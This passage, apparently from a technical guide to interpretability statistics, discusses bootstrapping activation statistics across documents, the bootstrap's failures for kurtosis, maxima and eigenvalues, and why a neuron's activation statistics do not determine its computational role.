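where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. Here the clusters are documents, and ρ is the share of an activation's variance that comes from differences between documents.

With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 ≈ 51. A million tokens from 1,000 documents therefore give about as much precision as 19,600 independent tokens, and a confidence interval from resampling individual tokens would be about a seventh of the correct width. The table shows other ways to collect text, assuming the same correlation.

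| Documents | Tokens from each | Total tokens | Design effect | Equivalent independent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 51 | 19,600 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 501 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 6 | 168,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 51 | 196,000 |

Using ten times as many tokens from the same documents barely improves the estimate's precision. Spreading a million tokens over ten times as many documents increases the effective sample size more than eightfold. If only 100 tokens per document go into the statistic, they should come from a random place in the document, with the earlier text still in the model's context, so that the sample doesn't consist entirely of openings.

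The formula can also be solved for the within-document correlation. In the Portuguese example, the variance of the number of firings is about 113 times as large when we resample documents as when we resample tokens, so the correlation is (113 − 1)/999, or about 0.11. For estimating the firing rate, the million tokens are equivalent to fewer than 9,000 independent ones, which would contain about two firings.

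The correlation within documents differs between components, so a single design effect can't be used for a whole layer. A neuron that detects a comma before the current token probably has a low correlation, since commas occur in most documents. At the other extreme, *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if all the patients in a cluster are identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one. A neuron that took one value throughout French documents and another throughout English ones would come close to this, and a million tokens from 1,000 documents would give only as much information as 1,000 independent tokens. Resampling documents accounts for the correlation automatically, even if documents differ in length.

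Sometimes documents aren't independent either. If a corpus contains hundreds of pages from one website, the website is a better unit to resample. Neuroscientists, who record many neurons in each of a few animals, often resample at more than one level. Saravanan and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, compared this approach with other tests on simulated recordings. *Quantification of the effect of hemodynamic occlusion in two-photon imaging*, a study of mouse cortex, uses it by drawing imaging sites with replacement, then neurons from the chosen sites, and repeating this 10,000 times. For text, it is simpler to keep each chosen document whole, because differences between document totals already include the variation between tokens.

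If the corpus has fixed proportions, such as 80% web pages and 20% code, it is better to resample within each part. Otherwise some resamples would contain 18% code and others 22%, and the interval would include variation that the corpus design rules out.

### Which statistics the method suits

Means, variances and firing fractions are computed from averages over documents, and the bootstrap generally works well for them if no single document dominates. It usually works for medians and moderate percentiles too. For a firing fraction, the number of documents in which the neuron fires matters more than the total number of firings. If a neuron fires in k documents, a resample misses all of them with probability about e^(−k). For k = 3 this is about 5%, so the 95% interval includes zero, even though a neuron that fired can't have a firing fraction of zero.

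Kurtosis is less reliable because it averages fourth powers. Suppose a neuron has Gaussian activations on a million tokens, except for one value 30 standard deviations from the mean. That value adds 30⁴/1,000,000 = 0.81 to the kurtosis, which would otherwise be 3. Resamples with zero, one or two copies of the document containing that value have kurtoses of about 3.0, 3.8 and 4.6, so a plot of the bootstrap values would show separate clumps. Such clumps are a sign that one document determines the result, and they are easy to miss if one looks only at the interval.

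When the tails are heavy, estimates of kurtosis improve slowly with more data. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 9, but the fourth power of its values has infinite variance. Halving the typical error of the kurtosis estimate therefore takes about 32 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary mean, and the bootstrap interval is unreliable even in large samples. Activations have a largest possible value, so they can't follow this distribution exactly, but a sample of them can behave in much the same way until it is large enough to include the rare extremes. A high percentile, such as the 99.9th, is often a more stable description of the same tail.

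The bootstrap doesn't work for maxima. No resample can contain a value above the sample's maximum, and about 63% of resamples contain that maximum, so the interval ends at the largest activation seen so far, even though the next one might be much larger. The Pythia neuron's strongest activations turned out to fall on German words beginning with "Schönhe". If the smaller sample didn't contain those words, resampling it could not have produced them. The average of each document's maximum is safer to bootstrap because it is an ordinary mean over documents.

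The same limit applies to neurons that never fired. Every resample gives a firing fraction of zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. The 3/N bound is appropriate here, with N as the number of documents if tokens are correlated. A neuron that never fired in 20,000 documents fires in at most about 0.015% of documents from that corpus, with 95% confidence.

### Eigenvalues

The bootstrap can be badly wrong for eigenvalues, even with a thousand independent rows and no extreme values. In *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) simulated data with 1,000 rows, varying numbers of coordinates, and true covariance eigenvalues all equal to 1. They drew 999 resamples from each dataset and compared the variance of the largest eigenvalue across resamples with its true variance across 1,000 datasets. With Gaussian data, the bootstrap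 variance was four times too large for 100 coordinates and up to 60 times too large for 500.

The largest sample eigenvalue was also too high even before resampling. With 500 coordinates, it averaged 2.88 when the true value was 1. The bootstrap did not estimate this bias reliably. Percentile intervals from the resamples rarely contained the true value. Intervals based on the bootstrap variance did, but only because they were far too wide, so they often couldn't distinguish a larger eigenvalue from the rest.

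El Karoui and Purdom attribute the failure to how resampling reweights the rows. A row drawn four times contributes as much to the covariance as a single row twice as long, so resampling has the same effect as giving rows of similar length very different lengths. When the number of coordinates is a sizeable fraction of the number of rows, this changes the whole spectrum.

The bootstrap works for a few large eigenvalues only if they are well separated from the others. When the top eigenvalue was about 3.1 and the other 499 were 1, the bootstrap still overstated the top eigenvalue's variance by a factor of 2.2.

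Yao and Lopes (2021), in *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA*, give a more quantitative condition. If the leading eigenvalues are separated, the error in the bootstrap distribution is at most of order r/√n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rows and r is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. With one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, r is about 2, so r/√n is about 0.02 for 10,000 rows. If r is 500 with the same number of rows, r/√n is 5, and the bound is useless because the error is a difference between probabilities and can't exceed 1.

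In simulations with 50 to 500 rows and up to 200 coordinates, Yao and Lopes built simultaneous confidence intervals for the top five eigenvalues. When the k-th eigenvalue was proportional to k^(−1.3), coverage was close to the intended 95%, even with fewer rows than coordinates. When the decay was slower, k^(−0.7), and there were 200 coordinates but fewer than 200 rows, bootstrapping the logarithms of the eigenvalues gave clearly too little coverage. Bootstrapping their square roots tended to err toward too much coverage, which is safer.

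These results assume independent rows, but tokens from the same document aren't independent. With 10 million tokens and 4,096 coordinates, the ratio of coordinates to rows is 0.0004. If the design effect of 51 applied, the effective ratio would still be small, at about 0.02. With the same design effect, a layer measured on 100,000 tokens would have a ratio of about 2, well above the ratios at which the bootstrap was already inaccurate in the simulations.

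### Why resampling lowers the participation ratio

The problem is clearest for the participation ratio, because we can calculate the error. Suppose the activation vectors are centred, independent and of length 1. The reciprocal of the participation ratio is then the average squared dot product over all pairs of rows. Chun and colleagues showed that, in a sample of n rows, pairing each row with itself adds about 1/n to this average.

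Resampling adds the same amount again. If we pick two positions in a resample at random, they are the same position with probability 1/n, which gives a squared dot product of 1. Otherwise they hold two independent draws from the original sample, and the expected value is the average over all pairs in that sample, self-pairs included. So, approximately,

1/(value in a resample) = 1/(estimate from the sample) + 1/n.

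In the earlier example with 1,000 independent rows and sampled neurons, the estimate was 308 and the true value was 500. Resamples would average about 1/(1/308 + 0.001), or 236. With rows of equal length, 95% of the resamples would fall within about 5 of 236, so the interval would exclude both the estimate and the true value.

For a language model, where every coordinate is available, the values for a true participation ratio of 500 are as follows.

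| Independent rows | Estimate from the sample | Average over resamples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 333 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 476 | 455 |
| 100,000 | 498 | 495 |

When the average over resamples is well below the original estimate, that is therefore a useful warning that the original estimate is too low. If we resample documents, the amount added is between 1/(number of tokens) and 1/(number of documents), depending on how similar the tokens within a document are.

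The corrected estimator doesn't solve this, because copies of a row occupy different positions in a resample, so the software treats them as different rows. With 1,000 rows, an accurate estimate of 500 would fall to about 333 in the resamples. Fixing this requires excluding pairs of copies as well.

The entropy-based effective rank has no equally simple formula, but the loss of distinct rows affects it too. A resample of 256 tokens contains about 162 distinct ones on average, which caps the effective rank at about 161 after centring.

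### Alternatives without duplicates

The simplest alternative is to split the documents at random into two halves and compute the statistic on each. This works well for rankings, such as listing the 1% of neurons with the highest kurtosis in each half and counting how many are on both lists. Agreement between halves doesn't rule out bias, though. If the true participation ratio is 500 and there are 1,000 independent rows, each half has 500 rows and both would give an estimate of about 250.

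Subsampling recomputes the statistic many times, each time on a smaller set of documents drawn without replacement. For an average over documents, the standard deviation across random halves estimates the standard error of the full sample without rescaling. For subsamples of b out of D documents, the estimate is the standard deviation times √(b/(D − b)). Statistics that converge more slowly, such as the kurtosis of heavy-tailed activations, need a different factor.

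Plotting the statistic against the amount of text is also useful. Chun and colleagues describe this as a common workaround for dimensionality, in which researchers check by eye whether the curve levels off and sometimes extrapolate if it doesn't. For the participation ratio, it is better to plot the reciprocal of the estimate against 1/n, where n is the number of independent rows. If the true value is 500, then 250, 500 and 1,000 rows give estimates of about 167, 250 and 333, whose reciprocals are 0.006, 0.004 and 0.003. These points lie on a straight line that reaches 0.002, or 1/500, at 1/n = 0. If the points curve, the assumptions behind the line have failed and the extrapolation isn't safe.

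*Computationally tractable nonparametric bootstrap of high-dimensional sample covariance matrices* (Dette and Rohde, 2024) presents a bootstrap for the whole spectrum. When the ordinary bootstrap fails, a standard remedy is to draw resamples much smaller than the original sample. Reducing only the number of rows would raise the ratio of coordinates to rows and distort the spectrum, so the method also reduces the number of coordinates in the same proportion. In an example with 80,000 rows and 40,000 coordinates, an ordinary resample gave a poor approximation to the expected spectrum, while 8,000 rows and 4,000 randomly chosen coordinates gave a reasonable one. The smaller matrices also take much less computation to analyse.

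The method requires that the chosen coordinates have nearly the same spectrum as the full set. This holds for uncorrelated coordinates but is doubtful for many layers. For example, if 100 underlying directions drive all 4,096 coordinates, only 2.4% of the full layer's eigenvalues are above zero, compared with about 24% for a random tenth of the coordinates.

In *Bootstrapping spectral statistics in high dimensions*, Lopes and Blandino (2017) propose a parametric method that simulates new data from a fitted model instead of resampling rows. In their simulations, it also worked for some statistics their theory doesn't cover, including the largest eigenvalue. Applying it to tokens would require modeling the correlation within documents, so subsampling whole documents and plotting the curve seems more practical for most layers.

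### Stability under changes of method

These checks measure only how much a result depends on which documents were sampled. They don't test the choice of corpus, context length, threshold, formula or training run. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) separates variance (sensitivity to the sampled data) from robustness (sensitivity to the method). The paper studies circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that supposedly produce a given behavior. Its numbers therefore don't apply directly to means or effective ranks, but its design is a good model for testing any result that is a list of selected components.

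The study tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: choosing the right name in a short story, making a verb agree with its subject, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. The methods score a connection on one prompt by estimating how much the output would change if the connection carried its value from an altered prompt. They then combine each connection's scores over a dataset and select the most important connections.

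They repeated the whole process on 100 bootstrap datasets and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index. They did the same with new prompts from the same generator and with paraphrased prompts. They tested paraphrased prompts on only five combinations of model and task, so the last column shows averages over those five.

| Change to the data | Mean overlap reported | Mean overlap on the same five combinations |
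|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the selected connections are sensitive to the composition of the dataset, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But overlap was much lower for the bootstrap than for new prompts, and the two should be close if the bootstrap imitates new sampling well. The bootstrap may therefore exaggerate the instability here. The bootstrap circuits also disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs, compared with 30% for new prompts, which suggests that the two conditions differed in some other way, such as dataset size.

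Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Every resample produced the same circuit for verb agreement in GPT-2 small, while the mean overlap was 0.33 for the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

Changing the method on fixed data could have a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two ways of computing the scores for the year task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so they shared three. On the name task, a circuit of nine connections shared only one with the reference circuit of six, for an overlap of 0.071. In circuits this small, one connection more or less changes the overlap considerably, but that alone doesn't explain such a large disagreement. The two circuits for the year task had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19, so the error rate couldn't have shown which was the better description.

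Méloux and colleagues note that the instability could arise because several different circuits explain the behavior equally well, in which case even unlimited data wouldn't single one out, or it could come from noise in the scores. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The same test would suit a list of neurons selected for high kurtosis, though the threshold would be just as tentative. The list should also be compared with one selected by a different measure, since lists based on kurtosis and on Wasserstein distance shared at most 44% of their neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

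The unit to resample should match the claim. Documents are the right unit for a claim about one trained model on one corpus. A claim about models of a certain design requires resampling training runs, and more text doesn't make up for too few runs. With three runs, as in the comparison of massive activations in Pythia-410m, a bootstrap over runs has only ten distinct resamples, so it is better to list the three results.

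A stable statistic can also be a poor measure of what the researcher wanted to know. If the software centred the matrix along the wrong axis, the effective rank would presumably be about as steady across samples as the correct one. Stability is also not evidence that a component is meaningful. A randomly chosen direction in the residual stream has a mean, a variance and a firing fraction too, and with enough documents their bootstrap intervals would be just as narrow as a neuron's.

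## Why these statistics do not determine what a component does

Even a statistic that is stable across samples gives no information about how the rest of the network uses the values. Two components can share every statistic described so far and push the output in opposite directions. Components can also have exactly the same effect despite very different statistics.

### Computational role

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature's computational role as what it contributes to the desired output once the network has computed its value. A "feature" here is a property of the input that the network has to report, not a learned feature of a sparse autoencoder. In one example, a network reports whether a sentence contains the word "cake" in one output and whether the sentence is grammatical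 in another. The two features have the same role because each determines one output, even though grammaticality is much harder to compute.

A component's role is what its activations contribute to the network's output. For a neuron in a language model, we have to extend Lampinen et al.'s definition to cover when the neuron is active as well as what its activity then does. This is because in an experiment with chosen features, the researcher knows in advance which inputs have each feature, but nobody knows this for a neuron in a language model. The invented "Lisbon" neuron, for example, might be described as raising the probability of "Portugal" after the name of a Portuguese city.

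### Moving activations between tokens

The mean, variance, firing fraction and kurtosis depend only on a component's activation values, not on which token each value belongs to. The component's role also depends on the tokens, because a contribution that helps on one token may be useless or harmful on another. Two components with the same activation values in a different order therefore have the same values for all four statistics but can have different roles.

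The Lisbon neuron's six activations are −0.4, −0.2, −0.5, 2.9, −0.3 and −0.3. Swapping the values on "Lisbon" and "Tuesday" leaves the mean at 0.2, the variance at 1.47 and the firing fraction above zero at 1/6, but the neuron now responds to a day of the week. These six values can be assigned to the six tokens in 360 different ways, all of which give the same histogram.

The same argument applies to a vector activation if we shuffle whole rows of the table, since this leaves the covariance matrix and the effective rank unchanged. Shuffling only one neuron's column would change its covariances with the other neurons. Effective rank therefore depends on how the neurons' activations vary together, but not on which piece of text produced each row.

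The argument does not depend on whether a real network would produce a shuffled table. Voita and colleagues found thousands of neurons in OPT that each detect a particular token, such as "weather". Two neurons that detect different tokens would have almost the same statistics if the tokens were equally common and the neurons fired equally strongly.

Computing the statistics separately for each source narrows the possibilities. Firing fractions for French and English text would reveal a swap of values between the languages, but not between two French words. Bootstrap intervals don't help either if the values move only within documents, because each document's totals stay the same.

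### Changing the output weights

On a fixed text, a neuron's activations depend on the earlier layers and on the neuron's own input weights. Its output vector has no influence on them, but it determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Changing the output vector therefore leaves all the neuron's statistics exactly as they were and can change its effect completely. If the Lisbon neuron's output vector raises the probability of "Portugal", reversing the vector makes the same activations lower it. Setting the vector to zero removes the effect altogether. (The text has to be fixed because a model that writes its own text might write something different after the change, which would alter the later activations.)

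In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) build networks with different internal activity but identical outputs. In one construction, they add neurons with arbitrary input weights and zero output weights. These neurons can have almost any mean, firing fraction or kurtosis, but they don't affect the output. In another, they duplicate a neuron and halve the output weights of both copies. Each copy then has the same statistics as the original but half its effect.

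The statistics of other components do not determine their effects either. A head's output or a state of the residual stream affects the prediction only through the weights of later layers, which do not influence its distribution. Weighting a neuron's activations by the length of its output vector would reveal a neuron with zero output weights, but not one whose contribution later layers cancel or do not use.

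A component can also correlate strongly with a property but have little effect on the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares two sparse autoencoders in an image classifier, one trained on activations and one on contributions to the output. Removing units chosen with the contribution-based autoencoder affected the intended class more specifically. In the last feed-forward layers, the effect fell to the baseline for both autoencoders, although their features still correlated strongly with the classes.

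### Rescaling and changes of basis

The statistics can also change while the role stays the same, which is the reverse of the two arguments above. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output vector, as in the earlier example, does not change what it adds to the stream. The same is true of multiplying and dividing by any positive factor a, because ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z). The table shows what happens to the Lisbon neuron's activations after ReLU when a is 10.

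| Statistic | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| Variance | 1.17 | 117 |
| Firing fraction above 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Firing fraction above 5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Kurtosis | 4.2 | 4.2 |

A difference in mean or variance between two neurons therefore does not show that their roles differ. Rescaling a neuron this way also changes the layer's effective rank. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons, each with a variance of 1, rescaling one of them produces the spectrum used earlier, with one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 of 1. The participation ratio falls from 100 to 3.9 and the effective rank from 100 to 88, but the network still computes the same function.

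GELU and SiLU don't scale this way, so the identity isn't exact for plain neurons that use them. It is exact for a gated neuron's up-projection, which doesn't pass through the nonlinearity.

The activations inside an attention head can vary even more freely without affecting its output. Let V be the matrix that produces the head's value vectors, O its output matrix and A its attention weights. For an input X (one row per token), the head's output is A X V O. We can replace V with VT and O with T⁻¹O for any invertible matrix T without changing the output, because T and T⁻¹ cancel. The result vector, A X V, becomes A X V T. If its covariance matrix has no zero eigenvalues, some choice of T makes all the eigenvalues equal. For a head with 128 coordinates, the result vector's effective rank is then 128. A different T, which stretches one direction far more than the others, brings it close to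 1. The effective rank of the head's output is a better statistic to report because it doesn't depend on T.

*FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses changes of this kind to make language models easier to compress. Most current models rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. The changes to queries and keys can therefore only rotate and scale each pair, which is less freedom than values allow. Heads that share the same values must also share the same T.

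Kurtosis can change even when the model's computation does not. Rescaling a neuron by a constant leaves its kurtosis fixed, but rescaling each token by a different amount, based on the size of its residual stream, can change it. If we adjust everything added to the stream to match, the normalisation before the final matrix removes the difference. In the second block of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this rescaling reduced the kurtosis of the feed-forward activations from 2,278 to 544.

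Rotating the residual stream also has a practical use. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) used rotations to remove outliers from a model's hidden states before storing its weights and activations in 4 bits. The outliers greatly affect compression, but the model can compute the same function without them.

Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed as a grid, looked like a picture of two elephants. The adjustment did not change the predicted digit for any training image. Preserving the predicted digits is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs identical, but the result shows how little a correct answer constrains the activations behind it.

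### An easy feature and a hard one

These arguments show what is possible, often in networks that a researcher has altered by hand. Ordinary training might still give similar statistics to components with similar roles. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this by training networks on tasks where they controlled the roles.

In the simplest experiment, a feed-forward network with four hidden layers received a list of zeros and ones and had to answer a yes-or-no question about each of two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The features were statistically independent, and each had its own output, computed as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so they played equivalent roles. After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on data it had not seen.

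Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented a feature by using linear regression to predict each neuron's activation from the feature's value. They then calculated the share of the layer's total variance that the prediction explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on what the results mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

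Both answers were still perfect because output weights 3.2 times as large make up for a tenth of the variance, which corresponds to a shift in the activations about 3.2 times smaller. Variance measures the shift but not the output weights. This experiment shows that the rescaling argument applies to a trained network.

The bias also affects single neurons. More neurons carried information about the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one. Labelling each neuron by the feature that explains most of its variance would have missed most of the neurons involved in the hard task. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) similarly argues that, in networks that perform several tasks, knowing how features are spread over neurons doesn't answer the causal question of whether one task can be disrupted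 while another is spared.

#### Training order

Networks learn the easy feature first, which might be why it explains more of the variance. To test this, the 2024 study trained some networks on one feature until they had mastered it, then added the other. The gap in variance explained changed little when networks started with the easy feature and narrowed when they started with the hard one, but the easy feature still explained more.

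Part of the remaining gap came from how the study measured the hard feature. A network can compute whether a sum is odd through various intermediate steps, and neurons that represent those steps vary with the four inputs but not with the final answer. When the team used a broader measure, which counted all the variance explained by the 16 possible input combinations, the gap disappeared if the hard feature was trained first but remained large if training was simultaneous. The 5% figure therefore understates how much of the layer served the hard task, but the broader measure alone doesn't remove the bias.

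The study also found that features present in 10% of the data explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because the network learns common features earlier. The rarer features would also contribute less variance if both kinds shifted activations by the same distance. A yes-or-no feature that shifts an activation by a distance d on a share p of inputs contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance, which is 0.25d² when p is 50% and 0.09d² when p is 10%.

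#### Principal components

Researchers often simplify activations by keeping only the directions of largest variance, called the top principal components. In the easy-and-hard network, the first two components separated the inputs into clusters by the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible effect on those two components and appeared in the third. Each additional easy feature moved it back by one component, so with four easy features it appeared in the sixth.

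With only its top two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard question were no better than chance until it had at least four. Someone who looked only at a plot of the first two components would wrongly conclude that the network performed one simple task, and testing the restricted network on only the easy question would seem to confirm this.

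The team also checked that the directions they had found affected the output. For each feature, they took the difference between the average activations with and without it, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the answer for that feature on every test input without changing the other answer, except when the change to the hard feature was extremely large. Smaller changes were enough to flip the answer for the hard feature, as one would expect if its output weights are larger.

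Something similar may happen in language models. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, a single-author preprint from a compression company, Salfati (2026) restricted GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 to its top principal components.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

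The test used only 16 samples of text, and errors from several blocks probably compounded. Massive activations can also dominate the variance shares. After block 3, two directions accounted for 90% of the variance, which ordinary differences between words can't easily explain. The result is good evidence that keeping 95% of the variance can leave out most of what a model needs, but weaker evidence about how much ordinary low-variance directions matter.

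Salfati proposes measuring a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. He found that sensitivity was about the same in all directions and concluded that importance is spread broadly. That doesn't follow, because with roughly uniform sensitivity the product is about as concentrated as the variance. By this measure, the top eight directions should be nearly enough, but the perplexities in the table show that they aren't.

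*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a clearer case of one direction distorting an average. In DINOv2, an image model, a single direction accounts for 96.2% of the variance. Autoencoders failed to explain only 1.3% of the total variance, but 34.3% of the variance in the content of the images. The paper also reports that one direction accounts for 93–94% of the variance at two layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B.

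Low variance doesn't make a direction important either. In the easy-and-hard network, the last hidden layer had 64 neurons and only two outputs, so at most two directions could affect the answers. According to the 2025 paper, an analysis that ignored variance and treated all directions equally would mostly study noise. In attention outputs, Wang and colleagues found that many low-variance directions were dispensable.

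#### Other networks

Transformers and image classifiers also showed a bias, but not always towards simple features. Image classifiers without residual connections devoted most variance to an object's colour, which they learned first. ResNets, which have residual connections, also learned colour first but devoted more variance to shape. The ResNets' bias reversed when the images contained other objects that the network had to ignore. In the feed-forward networks, adding dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) reversed the bias with some optimisers, including Adam, but not with plain gradient descent.

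The transformers represented earlier outputs in the sequence more strongly than later ones. On a task with nested brackets, the final layer of the decoder, which writes the answer, favoured the simplest feature, while the final layer of the encoder, which reads the input, favoured nesting depth.

The study shows that variance can differ tenfold after ordinary training even when roles and accuracy are equal. The networks were small and trained on artificial classification tasks, and the main measurements covered only what linear regression can detect. The study doesn't establish how large the biases are in a modern language model.

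### Computing on encrypted values

The 2025 paper gives a stronger example, from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets people calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version for addition encrypts each number by adding a secret random digit and keeping only the last digit of the result. With the secret digits 8 and 5, the numbers 3 and 4 become 1 and 9. These add up to 10, whose last digit is 0. To decrypt this result, we subtract the sum of the secret digits, 13, and take the remainder after dividing by 10. This turns −13 into 7, the correct sum.

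If the secret digits are random, every encrypted digit is equally likely, whatever the original numbers are. A histogram of encrypted values would therefore be flat whether the numbers were prices, ages or temperatures. Fully homomorphic schemes are much more complicated, but they support both addition and multiplication, and therefore any calculation built from the two.

Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute systematically with values whose distribution gives almost no information about the computation. It is not evidence that neural networks do this. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many uses, and suggest that similar practical constraints may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

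### What training adds

That suggestion leads to the best defence of using activation statistics as evidence about roles. The arguments from reassignment, output weights and rescaling rest on comparisons among all possible networks, but researchers study trained ones. If training makes some distributions more likely for some roles, a neuron's statistics are evidence about its role. Universal neurons in GPT-2 are an encouraging example because they tend to have high kurtosis and many have simple descriptions.

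Braun and colleagues provide some theory for this view. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer and asked which of the many equivalent solutions suffer least when random noise is added to the weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises with the total squared size of the hidden activations plus the total squared size of the output weights. For a single hidden neuron, call these two quantities A and B. Rescaling the neuron by a changes their sum to

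a²A + B/a².

If A is 16 and B is 1, the sum is 17 at a = 1 and reaches its minimum of 8 at a = 1/2. So although infinitely many scales give the same function, one of them is the most robust to noise in the weights.

For the whole layer, the most robust solutions are the same up to a rotation or reflection, so the training data fix the eigenvalues of the activations and therefore the effective rank. The mean, sparsity and kurtosis of a single coordinate still depend on the rotation. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not restrict the solutions in this way. Simulations with ReLU networks gave broadly similar results. Networks with rescaled, duplicated or useless extra neurons got worse faster as noise in the weights increased.

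The theorem covers only linear networks with one hidden layer. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods which favour small weights may produce a similar pressure, but how closely the training of large language models fits this description is an open question. Different networks could also have similar activations simply because the same easy features dominate all of them, a possibility the 2025 paper raises.

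Even if high kurtosis is evidence that a neuron detects a single word, we still have to measure how strong that evidence is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the 10,000 neurons in a layer are single-word detectors, and that kurtosis exceeds 20 in 80% of the detectors and 5% of the other neurons. Then 80 detectors and 495 other neurons would exceed 20, so a neuron above that threshold would have a 14% chance of being a detector, compared with 1% for a neuron picked at random. Kurtosis would therefore be useful for choosing which neurons to examine first, but most of the neurons chosen would not be detectors.

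To do this calculation with real numbers, researchers need a set of neurons whose roles they have established by other means. If they found those neurons by looking for high kurtosis or variance, the set will contain too many neurons with those properties and make the statistic look more reliable than it is. The 2024 study raises a similar concern about interventions, because researchers usually choose their targets by first looking at correlations or strong signals.

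A rule for inferring function from these statistics may also not carry over to another model. A rule linking high variance to colour, calibrated on image classifiers without residual connections, would have been wrong for the ResNets trained on the same images. Researchers would have to recalibrate the rule for each architecture and training method, and probably for each layer and corpus.

The reassignment argument also applies to calibration. Two neurons that detect equally common words have the same statistics, so calibration can't show which word each detects. It also can't show whether a neuron raises or lowers the probability of a word, unless that difference happens to correlate with a difference in the activation distribution. The defence seems convincing for broad categories, such as "probably responds to something rare", but much less so for specific roles.

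### Roles that the statistics rule out

Some statistics can rule out a role without calibration. If a component has exactly the same activation on every token of a corpus, it can't distinguish between those tokens, so it can't be detecting French, negation or anything else that varies across the corpus. Its constant value may still be essential to the model. For example, the massive activations in LLaMA2 barely vary, but setting them to zero ruins the model's performance.

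A small variance is not enough to exclude a role, because a long output vector or the later layers can amplify small differences.

A neuron's firing fraction limits how well it can detect a given property. Suppose someone claims that a neuron detects a property that occurs on 5% of tokens. If the neuron fires on only 0.1% of tokens, it misses at least 98% of the cases. If it fires on 10% of tokens, at least half of its firings are on tokens without the property. These limits hold regardless of which tokens the neuron fired on, but both percentages must come from the same corpus, and the firing threshold must match the one in the claim.

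A ReLU neuron that never fires on a corpus adds nothing to the residual stream on that corpus. A neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens writes to the stream at only those positions, but it could affect predictions at many more, because attention can carry what it wrote at the token "Lisbon" to every later token in the document.

If the covariance matrix of a layer's activations on a corpus has only k nonzero eigenvalues, the activations vary along only k directions, and a linear readout can recover at most k uncorrelated quantities from them. An invertible change of basis doesn't alter k. A low participation ratio sets no such limit, because later layers can still use directions with little variance.

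## Testing a component's role and wording the claim

To support a claim about a component's role, we need three facts besides its summary statistics: which inputs activate it, what its output weights add to the residual stream, and how the model's output changes when we alter its activation. None of these is enough alone. For example, a neuron could fire on French text and add a vector that raises the probability of French words, but removing it might not change the model's output because other neurons have the same effect.

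### Inputs and output weights

To find out what activates a neuron, researchers usually read examples from across its range of activation values, write a description, and test it on new text. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) have a language model write 40 texts that fit a description and 40 that don't. The description passes if the neuron's highest activation in each text is, on average, significantly greater for the texts that fit. A pass shows that the described property activates the neuron, but doesn't rule out that other properties do too.

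We can measure a neuron's direct effect on each token's score by multiplying its output vector by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score (a logit) for every next token. The result has one number per vocabulary token, positive if the neuron raises that token's score and negative if it lowers it. Avrahamy and colleagues found that these numbers tend to have high kurtosis in neurons that promote a single concept. The median neuron on a published list of single-concept neurons had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. This kurtosis is computed from the weights alone, so it isn't comparable with the kurtosis of a neuron's activations over a corpus.

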